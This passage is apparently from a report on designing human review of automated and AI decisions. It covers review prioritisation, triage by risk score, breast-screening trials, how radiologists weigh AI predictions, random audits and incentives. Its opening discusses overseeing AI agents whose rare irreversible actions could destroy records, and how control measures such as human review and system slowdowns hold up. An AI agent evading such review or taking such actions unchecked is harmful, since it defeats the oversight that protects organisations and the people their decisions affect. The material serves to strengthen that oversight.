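Rare disasters are harder to rank. Suppose an AI agent's next action has one chance in 100,000 of destroying records worth $50 million, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on it has an 80% chance of noticing. The review is worth $40 a minute, ten times the agency's shadow price. If the true chance is one in a million, the review is worth $4 a minute, just enough to justify it. Few organisations have enough experience to tell these probabilities apart. Expected loss also understates the danger to an organisation that could not survive the disaster, since years of small savings elsewhere would not make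 up for its collapse.

A more cautious approach takes such actions out of the ranking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people continue to review irreversible or high-impact ones. If reviewers have too much to do, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding staff, so that actions wait for review instead of going through without it. This approach depends on keeping the number of actions that require review small. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, but a company that required approval for every message would soon have the long queues that form near full capacity.

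### Losses that fall on someone else

The formula doesn't specify whose losses count. Suppose 5% of refusals of a certain kind are wrong, each wrong refusal costs the claimant $2,400, and a six-minute review catches 80% of the errors. Counting claimants' losses, a review is worth $16 a minute and goes to the top of the list. But a wrong refusal may cost the agency only $60 on average, for handling the few appeals that follow. By that measure the same review is worth 40 cents a minute, and at a shadow price of $4 a minute nobody would do it. If the agency also counts the benefits it avoids paying, catching the error looks like a loss.

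An agency can make this mistake without ill will, because overpayments appear in its accounts and the hardship of people it wrongly refuses does not. It could correct the ranking by estimating losses for everyone a decision affects. Dollars would still be an imperfect measure, because losing $200 can mean a missed rent payment for one claimant and very little for another. A ranking in dollars therefore favours people with larger sums at stake over people with less money.

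Catch rates can also put a group at a disadvantage. If few reviewers read Polish, the team will miss more errors in claims with Polish documents. Reviewing those claims is then worth less, so they rank lower. That ranking makes sense for a single day, when staffing is fixed. Over a year, the agency could hire a Polish speaker, and it should compare the cost with the errors she would catch, including those in claims that now rank too low to be reviewed.

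### Reviews that people have a right to

Some people are entitled to a review even if it is unlikely to change the decision. If the law lets any claimant ask for a person to reconsider a refusal, the agency can't turn a claimant away because reviewing the claim is worth only $1 a minute. It has to set aside time for these requests first, then rank the other claims for the remaining time.

The shadow price measures what the right to a review costs other claimants. If 60 people a day ask for a six-minute review, they take up one reviewer's day. At $4 a minute, that time could have prevented $1,440 of losses elsewhere. If the requested reviews prevent $360, the net cost is $1,080 a day, which falls on people whose claims were decided wrongly and never reviewed.

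The right may still be justified, because a claimant may be owed an explanation from someone who has considered her circumstances, whether or not the refusal was correct, and the formula leaves out the value of that explanation. The figure gives the legislature a reason to pay for more reviewers when it creates such a right. If requested reviews alone take more than 1,800 minutes a day, ranking can't help, and the agency has to hire staff or automate fewer decisions.

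### Catch rates that fall with workload

This section has so far treated the catch rate for each type of claim as fixed, but it falls if a reviewer has to hurry to get through more claims. Suppose she catches 60% of errors when she reads 40 claims a day, but only 35% when she reads 60. If 2% of claims contain an error, she would catch 48 errors in 100 days at the lower workload and 42 at the higher one. Reading the extra 20 claims a day reduces the number of errors she catches, even though each claim looks worth reading on its own.

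Fatigue creates a similar cost even if she never hurries. Suppose her catch rate falls by one percentage point with every claim she reads, and she has 30 housing claims ahead of her, each with an expected loss of $50. Reading another claim before them lowers her catch rate on all 30, which costs $15 in missed errors. She should skip the extra claim unless reviewing it is worth more than $15 plus the value of the time it takes. She should also read the claims most worth reviewing while she is freshest.

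Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built this effect into learning to defer. Their system takes into account both the case and how many cases the person has already handled. They assume that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up and then declines, in one example from a peak of 100% towards 70%. During training, the penalty for deferring a case increases whenever people receive more cases than the limit allows, so the system finds a shadow price by trial and error.

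When the same share of cases went to people, this system was more accurate than methods that assume human performance stays constant. But the people were simulated, with the kind of fatigue curves the researchers had assumed. The tests therefore show that ignoring fatigue lowers accuracy if people tire in this way, but they don't measure how fast real reviewers tire.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody recovers before the session ends, so their system can't schedule breaks. A half-hour break was enough to restore Mackworth's participants. A reviewer with three hours left who takes one gives up a sixth of her remaining time, so she catches more in total if the break raises her catch rate by more than a fifth, for example from 50% to just over 60%.

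Ranking cases by value per minute would give weaker reviewers fewer cases, but an organisation that has promised a fixed level of reliability may give them more. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when AI agents are reliable enough to deploy, calculated how much human review the agents would need at different assumed rates of review success. Lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases going to people by 23 percentage points, to about 76%. In 311 of the 496 arrangements tested, people had to review every case. If the extra work tires reviewers, their success rate falls again and they have to review still more cases to meet the target.

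## Triage: sending the risky cases to people

The benefits agency needs to estimate the chance that each claim is wrong in order to rank claims by what a review is worth. Triage means using this estimate, called a risk score, to decide which claims a person reviews and how closely. Suppose the agency scores a day's 10,000 claims and the 300 with the highest scores contain 120 of the 200 errors. If the five reviewers read those 300 and catch 80% of the errors they see, they stop 96. If they read 300 claims picked at random instead, they would see about six errors and stop about five.

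The score changes one term in the formula for errors that reach the public. Let *r* be the share of all errors that fall among the reviewed claims:

errors reaching the public = *Vp*(1 − *rd*)

If claims are chosen at random, *r* equals coverage, which is 3%. Choosing them by score raises *r* to 60%, although reviewers still read only 3% of claims, and 104 errors get through. Reviewers overlook 24 of these. The other 80 are among the 9,700 claims that nobody reads, or about one in 121. Better reviewers could not stop any of those 80. Five more reviewers, reading 300 of the remaining claims at random each day, would come across only two or three of them, so the agency needs a better score to find many more.

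Triage also raises the catch rate, because 40% of the claims in the reviewers' queue are wrong instead of 2%. The alert reviewer in the earlier signal detection example caught only 17% of errors when 2% of claims were wrong and both kinds of mistake were weighted equally. At 40%, her best threshold drops from 2.9 to 1.2 and she catches 79%. Only 0.8% of low-scoring claims are wrong, and at that rate she would catch about 8% of the errors, so the agency would gain little from asking her to read some of them as a precaution.

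### Calibration and confident errors

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 5% of the claims with a score of 5% turn out to be wrong. A calibrated score can still be useless for triage if, for example, it gives every claim the average error rate of 2%. A score that halved every true probability would be badly calibrated but would still put the right 300 claims at the top. The agency needs calibration to decide how many reviewers to employ or whether it can safely leave a claim unread, because it then has to compare the actual chance of error with the cost of a review.

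An organisation can correct a badly calibrated score if it has enough cases with known answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this for a language model that judged whether statements were true. They sorted its raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. They note that a designer can repeat this as the data gradually change. But to correct its low scores, the agency would have to check some low-scoring claims too.

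Even a calibrated score can be badly wrong for a particular kind of case. Suppose 100 of the 9,700 unread claims involve back pay, and the system gets 30 of them wrong. A score of 0.8% for every unread claim could be right on average but far too low for those 100. The woman's refusal would probably be among them. Her payslip was legible and the system applied a real rule to a clear figure, so nothing about the claim would have raised its score. Triage keeps errors with low scores away from reviewers, who might have caught them if claims were picked at random.

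New kinds of case cause a similar problem. Suppose a large employer changes the layout of its payslips, and the system starts to misread 100 more claims a day. The new layout did not appear in the data used to build the score, so these claims may get low scores. If they do, reviewers would still read the same top 300 claims, and the agency's count of corrections would stay at 96 while the number of errors reaching the public rose from 104 to 204. The agency could send claims that look unfamiliar to a person whatever their score, but that works only if its software can recognise that a layout is new.

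### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested triage on patients in Sweden's national screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the women were aged 40 to 74, and a commercial system scored the mammograms of about 53,000 of them from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two.

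*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women, after excluding 19. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. They are the closest thing a screening programme has to a count of errors that reached the public. The first three rows below come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), and the last from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field.

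| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it did. AusDoc's headline claims more than the trial showed, because the 12% difference could easily be due to chance.

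Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.031), mostly because radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise measured sensitivity without helping anyone. More encouragingly, the AI group had fewer large and fewer aggressive interval cancers, though the numbers were small.

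The saving in labour is clearer. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the AI group needed 44% fewer screen readings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, the average comes to 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, which accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

However, a radiologist still read every scan in the trial, and the score decided only which scans got a second reading. MASAI therefore gives no estimate of what happens to cancers in scans that nobody reads. To copy the trial's design, the agency would have to review every claim once and the riskiest claims twice, but it can read only 3% of its claims.

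The trial also did not test triage alone, because the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* both describe this support for detection. The marks may have produced all of the extra detection, and a hospital that adopted only the score might find fewer cancers than with double reading. To separate the effects of triage and the marks, a trial would need one group whose radiologists got the score without the marks and another in which pairs of radiologists read every scan with the marks.

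### Scans that no person reads

Other screening programmes that kept radiologists involved have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in a Danish programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while radiologists' reading fell by 33.5%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gain.

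The closest evidence on unread scans comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists and an AI system assessed the same mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and scans above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The researchers could therefore calculate how many cancers fewer readers would have found. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI with one radiologist would have found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone 0.98 times as many (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

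These figures suggest that a programme could leave low-scoring scans unread and miss few cancers or none. But radiologists had read every scan, so the calculation can't show how a programme would perform after years of leaving some unread. If new imaging equipment made the scores less reliable, a hospital might not notice, because no one would be reading the scans that the AI wrongly cleared.

Human reading is also an imperfect standard. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examined 257,671 Danish mammograms and found that the first radiologist detected 63.7% of cancers, and two radiologists with arbitration detected 73.9%. A programme that left a scan unread by radiologists would therefore give up only a chance of detection. How much it lost would depend on whether radiologists and the software miss the same cancers. *AI software as a third reader in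 breast cancer screening* reports that one commercial system, Transpara, correctly classifies most cancers that screening finds but only about half of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Many of the cancers that radiologists miss are therefore hard for the software too, and combining the two would not find them.

### How radiologists misuse a good prediction

Triage determines which cases a person sees, but an organisation must also decide whether to show that person the machine's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. Many chest conditions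 have no definitive test, so the researchers judged every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions. The clinical history did help them, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

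Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × weight of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds from her own reading

Someone who used both sources correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was not already in her own reading. In the model that best matched the radiologists' behaviour, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

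Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees an ambiguous shadow and puts the chance at 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based on the same shadow. The AI's report adds no information, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she reasons that the AI has raised the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, and multiplies her own odds by nine to reach 90%. At the low weight that the radiologists gave the AI, she ends up at 64%, which is still too high.

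Double-counting explains why the AI did harm. A radiologist who only underweighted the AI would adjust her judgment too little but in the right direction, so its predictions would never make her judgment worse. Radiologists can also give the AI too little weight in general and still follow it into particular mistakes, so the finding is compatible with the earlier evidence that wrong advice misleads them. In a separate experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect.

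Even so, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, as finding that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. Experience did not reliably predict who would benefit.

Months of practice with one system may change how people use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. As with the approval rates in Claude Code, we can't tell from these figures whether the radiologists had good reason to trust the AI more or were checking less carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled over the same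 period. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of diagnostic errors.

### Person, machine or both

If people combine evidence badly, an organisation may do better by giving each case to either a person or the machine, rather than both. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to compare three ways of handling a possible airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

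When a miss cost less than about $100, it was best to let the AI decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time cost more than the errors it would prevent. As the cost of a miss rose, it became better to give radiologists the cases on which the AI was unsure, up to 51% of the total, and in most of these they did better without seeing its prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction was seldom the best option, because even when it improved their reading, the AI alone usually did better still.

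If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would send many more cases to a radiologist with AI, so training that stopped double-counting would change the result. Another remedy is to change the AI. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's suggestion that a slightly weaker AI could produce a better team if it learned from information the person doesn't already have.

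Radiologists in MASAI's AI group all worked with the software, an arrangement this analysis rarely recommends, and they found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. This may be because MASAI's software marked a place on the image that radiologists could examine, while a bare probability gave them nothing to check. The software and the conditions also differed. Hospitals should be wary of applying either result to another tool without testing that tool.

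An organisation can use more than the AI's uncertainty to decide who gets a case. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes a way to identify groups of cases in which human judgment adds to what algorithms can predict, and applies it to chest X-rays using eight leading algorithms. An organisation with enough past cases could use the method to send people the groups of cases where they help.

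### A rule for dividing the work

A full comparison of arrangements would require a separate experiment for each one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky avoid this by measuring one curve, *V*(*x*), which is the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of *x*. The AI acting alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule is then to give a case to the machine when:

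max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

They estimated the curve by asking 1,501 people online to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with predictions from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. For statements the AI rated 50% likely to be true, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. At 24%, people were right about 73% of the time and would have been right 76% of the time if they had followed the AI. The rule therefore sent people the statements with AI probabilities between 33% and 69% and left the rest to the AI.

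A second experiment tested five arrangements on new participants. AI alone, for comparison, was right 73.3% of the time.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three AI signals, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

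Each result fell within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction from the first experiment. Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat having people decide all of them with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's prediction on their own share added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This agrees with the radiology results, but the reason for the errors was different. The radiologists needed to learn what the AI's prediction added, whereas these participants gave the AI roughly the right weight and trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' use of the AI would add 0.1. Amateurs may therefore need to learn the limits of their own knowledge.

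The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This was not quite true, because statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people. The method also treats all errors as equally serious unless the designer chooses another objective.

Because the curve describes people rather than a particular AI, it can also predict what happens when the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. Sol was right on 86.4% of statements. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy gain over using the AI alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone. These are predictions from the 2024 curve, and nobody has tested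 them on participants who work with Sol.

About half to two-thirds of Sol's errors are in statements that nobody reviews. A calibrated AI is wrong between 31% and 50% of the time on the statements that go to people, so those statements contain at most seven of the 13.6 errors Sol makes per 100 statements. Some of the unreviewed errors are faults in the answer key, since a check of 20 apparent errors found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The rest are confident mistakes, which better reviewers would not catch because they see only the uncertain cases.

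## Random checks: measuring errors and deterring carelessness

In the triage example, there were 80 errors among the 9,700 claims that nobody read. A real agency would not know that number. Its reviewers would find that 40% of the 300 highest-scoring claims were wrong, but they couldn't apply that rate to the rest, because the 300 were chosen for being unlike the rest. Applying it anyway would give an estimate of 3,880 errors, while trusting every low score would give an estimate of zero, and the agency couldn't tell from its records which was closer. To find out, reviewers have to read some low-scoring claims too, much as some medical laboratories re-examine slides already read as normal.

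A random check is a review of outputs chosen by chance, and organisations use it either to measure errors or to deter carelessness and cheating. An agency that checks a representative sample of claims can measure errors even if nobody outside the agency knows about the checks. Checks deter only people who know about them and stand to lose something when a check finds a fault.

### What a clean sample proves

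Suppose reviewers check 300 of the unread claims at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, a sample of *n* claims would contain no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 claims that probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

upper limit on the error rate = 3 ÷ number of claims checked

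The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch 80%, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, which allows about 121 errors among the 9,700 unread claims every day. An 80% catch rate is optimistic for this kind of reading. At an error rate of 0.8%, the alert reviewer in the triage example caught only about 8% of errors, because she had good reason to expect none. At that catch rate, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate as high as 12.5%. Reviewers who are measuring the error rate therefore need more time than usual and instructions to treat a missed error as serious. The agency also needs to estimate their catch rate, which it can do by planting known errors among the claims.

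False alarms distort the result in the other direction, and the agency can correct for both:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose reviewers flag 50 of 3,000 random claims, or 1.67%. If they catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct claims, the true error rate is about 0.84%. If they wrongly flag 1.5% of correct claims, the true rate is only 0.21%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in estimating the false alarm rate can matter more than a large one in estimating the catch rate, so a second reviewer should confirm each flagged error before the agency counts it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes a similar correction for AI systems that grade other AI systems. It estimates the grader's true and false positive rates on a small set of cases with known answers, then uses them in a statistical test whose own false positive rate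 stays under a set limit.

Checking a sample of 300 claims would take all five reviewers a day, so the agency might check 30 a day for ten days. With 80 errors a day among the unread claims, reviewers would find about two in the sample. Two errors in 300 is consistent with anywhere from about 10 to 290 errors a day. The agency would also struggle to notice the change in payslip layout that raised the unread errors from 80 to 180 a day, because the expected number found would rise only from two to between four and five. If the checks ran for 60 working days, the expected number would rise from 12 to 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

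### Disasters too rare to sample

Sampling fails for the rare disaster described earlier, in which one AI agent action in 100,000 destroys records worth $50 million. A random sample of 300 actions has a 0.3% chance of including one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, reviewers who catch 80% of these errors would have to check 375,000 actions and find none. At ten minutes each, that would take the agency's five reviewers more than eight years, and the software would have changed many times before they finished.

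Better sampling helps if people know which actions are dangerous. Suppose only one action in 1,000 can delete records. Every disastrous deletion then falls within that group, where the rate is one in 100, and 375 clean checks from the group are enough to support a limit of one in 100 on that rate. But these checks can miss disasters that happen in ways nobody has thought of.

### Correcting a machine's estimate

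Checks would go further if the agency could combine them with a cheap prediction for every claim. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to do this that makes no assumptions about the quality of the machine's predictions. For an error rate, the estimate is:

estimated rate = average prediction for all claims + average of (truth − prediction) in the checked sample

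Suppose a second AI system reads all 9,700 claims and predicts that 0.5% are wrong. In a random sample of 1,000, it predicts six errors and reviewers find nine. The prediction is too low by 3 in 1,000, so the agency adds 0.3 percentage points to the original 0.5% and gets 0.8%, or about 78 errors. If the system had predicted far too many errors, the correction would have been large and negative. Whether the predictions are too low or too high, the corrected estimate is right on average as long as the sample is random and the reviewers' verdicts are correct. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, the estimate will be too low, because the method treats their verdicts as the truth.

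Good predictions make the estimate more precise, because its uncertainty depends on how much the prediction errors vary from claim to claim, rather than on how much the claims themselves vary. Poor predictions can make it less precise than an estimate from the reviewers' sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by weighting the predictions, using a weight chosen from the data that falls towards zero when they don't help. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, for any fixed weight, the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are biased.

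If the 300 claims with the highest risk scores each have a 40% chance of error and the rest have a 0.8% chance, using the score would reduce the number of checks the agency needs to estimate the error rate across all 10,000 claims by nearly a quarter. It wouldn't reduce the number needed for the 9,700 unread claims alone, because it gives them all the same 0.8% chance. For that, the agency would need a prediction from another source, such as the second AI system, that distinguishes among those claims.

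Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the method's basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and draws on their experience to warn about comparisons between groups. Suppose the second system's predictions are two percentage points too low for claims with Polish documents and accurate for the rest. If the agency calculates one correction from the whole sample and adds it to both groups, the correction cancels out when the agency compares them, and the comparison is still wrong by two points. Checking more claims doesn't reduce that bias. The agency has to calculate a separate correction for each group, which requires enough checked claims in each.

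Random checks can select some claims more often than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes a method that collects more human labels where the model is uncertain and still produces valid confidence intervals. Every claim needs a known chance of selection, and each one checked is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance. A claim with a one in ten chance counts as ten claims, and one with a one in 500 chance counts as 500. A single error on a claim the agency was unlikely to check, because the model was confident about it, can therefore swing the whole estimate.

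### Sharing checks among many tasks

Most organisations have several error rates to estimate and one group of reviewers. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a budget of human labels among tasks when nobody knows in advance where the AI is reliable. Let *A* be the variation left in a task after making the best use of the AI's predictions, *w* the task's importance, *c* the cost of one label and *n* the number of labels. The aim is to:

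minimise Σ *wA* ÷ *n*, subject to Σ *cn* ≤ the budget

Adding one label to a task reduces that task's term by about *wA* ÷ *n*², so each extra label helps less than the one before. The best division equalises the gain per dollar across tasks, which makes *n* proportional to √(*wA* ÷ *c*). A task with four times the remaining variation gets twice as many labels, and a task whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many.

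*A* is unknown until people have labelled some cases. Ye and colleagues start with three labels per task, then give each new label to the task where it could plausibly do the most good, using a deliberately high estimate of *A* for tasks with few labels. Without that high estimate, a task that looked easy by chance in its first few cases might never get another label.

In a simulation of 100 survey questions, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels to match the accuracy of splitting labels equally among the questions. On real data, it saved at most 4.5%. These data came from 68 questions in a survey of over 2,000 people, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting each respondent's answers as their "digital twin". The real questions differed less in difficulty, so an equal split was already close to the best one. With fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question, the equal split did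 better.

That shortfall came mainly from yes-or-no questions, which matters for anyone counting rare errors. When the early answers to a question happened to be nearly all the same, the method estimated little variation and moved on to other questions while its answer was still inaccurate. At the agency, if a claim type had a 2% error rate, the first three claims checked would all be correct 94% of the time. An agency with a few dozen checks per claim type should probably divide them equally among the types, adjusting only for importance and cost. Those adjustments can help more than learning how difficult each type is. In scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed so that importance, cost and difficulty varied together, the method's error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split.

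### The chance of getting caught

A claimant could gain $100 by leaving a part-time job off the form. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other way. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *q* the chance that a check exposes it and *F* the penalty. A claimant who cares only about the average result expects *G* − *qF* from cheating and nothing from honesty, so honesty pays if:

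*q* × *F* ≥ *G*

With a penalty of $5,000, the agency needs a 2% chance of exposure. If reviewers catch 80% of the false claims they check, it has to check 2.5% of claims.

Under triage alone, a claimant who cheats on an ordinary-looking form has no chance of exposure, so no penalty would deter her. The agency's 30 random checks a day for measurement give each unread claim a 0.25% chance of exposure, so the penalty would have to be about $40,000 to deter cheating. With the $5,000 penalty, the agency would need about 243 random checks a day, which is most of its capacity.

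Becker's analysis explains the temptation to raise the penalty instead. Halving the chance of exposure and doubling the penalty leaves *qF* unchanged and saves half the cost of checking. Taken to the limit, this reasoning makes a tiny chance of an enormous fine the cheapest policy for people who are neutral or averse to risk. Becker doubted that offenders are either, citing evidence on serious crimes in the United States that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, which in his model means that they prefer risk. Large fines also fail to deter people who can't pay them, and an honest claimant who misread the form would face the same $40,000 penalty. An agency that relied on large fines would also check too few claims to learn how many were false.

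Economists have looked for cheaper ways to check reports when everyone but the reporter must pay to verify them. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) used this problem to explain why simple debt is so common. A lender who receives the agreed repayment does not need to inspect the borrower's books, and pays for an inspection only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay. The benefits agency could likewise skip checks on people who report an income above the limit, since they gain nothing by overstating it.

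Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that in very general circumstances an authority should audit only some reports, at random, and reward the people it audits and finds truthful. The reward helps when the penalty can't go higher. If someone can gain $100 by cheating and the maximum penalty is $900, deterring them takes a one-in-nine chance of being caught. Paying honest people $100 when they are audited raises the difference between honesty and cheating in an audit to $1,000, so a one-in-ten chance is enough.

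A successful policy of random checks is hard to keep up. If the checks deter all cheating, reviewers find none, and a manager who judges the checks by what they find will cancel them, which makes cheating worthwhile again. The agency therefore has to commit to a number of checks in advance and judge them by how much cheating they prevent, which it can't observe directly.

### Who pays when a machine errs

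The system that misread the woman's payslip has no financial incentives, so a fine would not change how it reads the next one. A penalty can only influence the people who decide how carefully to build, test and run the system, so it matters who bears it. If the agency pays for every error, a vendor that has already received its fee has little financial reason to fix how the system handles back pay.

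Suppose instead that the contract makes the vendor pay $5,000 for each error the agency finds. The agency checks 1% of claims at random and catches 80% of the errors in them, so each error costs the vendor $40 on average. A repair that prevents 50 errors a day saves the vendor $2,000 a day, so the vendor will make the repair if it costs less than that. But a wrong refusal costs the claimant $2,400 in the earlier example, and the vendor still ignores most of this harm. For the vendor's expected cost to equal the claimant's loss, the penalty would have to be $300,000 for each error found. The agency could achieve the same on average by using its random checks to estimate the total number of errors in a quarter and charging $2,400 for each.

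Penalties for vendor errors work only if the checks are random. If the vendor pays only for errors that triage sends to reviewers, and also supplies the risk score, it makes more money when its errors get low scores. Even an honest vendor would have reason to concentrate on preventing the errors that reviewers are likely to see. Penalties do little about faults that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost, and mainly raise the price of the contract in those cases because the vendor will charge for the risk.

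### Random and targeted inspections

Workplace safety provides some of the best evidence on both kinds of check. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Because OSHA targets dangerous industries and sites, inspected workplaces tend to have worse safety records than others, according to *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. This difference can hide any good the inspections do.

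California's safety agency chose some inspections at random, which allowed a fair comparison. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the comparison group.

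A larger study used a federal programme that identified dangerous workplaces and assigned some of their inspections by lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They then used machine learning to estimate the effect of choosing workplaces in other ways. Inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many. Inspecting those where the most injuries would otherwise occur would have done nearly as well. It therefore made little difference here whether workplaces were chosen by expected loss or by the value of a review, although that distinction reversed the ranking of claims at the benefits agency.

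These gains are calculated from past data, and OSHA has not tested the rules in practice. Still, the study is a good argument for random checks, even in an organisation that wants to target everything. Johnson and colleagues could estimate which workplaces respond to inspection only because a lottery had decided which ones were inspected. Better statistics can't fully fix the problem with OSHA's reliance on past injury rates, because employers supply the figures. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform, argues that this reliance leads inspectors to many firms that comply with the rules and away from dangerous ones that under-report injuries.

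The OSHA results show what happens at a workplace after inspectors visit. They don't measure deterrence in Becker's sense, which concerns firms that fear an inspection but never have one. An inspection can also make a workplace safer for years, whereas a reviewer who corrects one claim helps only that claimant unless the agency fixes the cause of the error.

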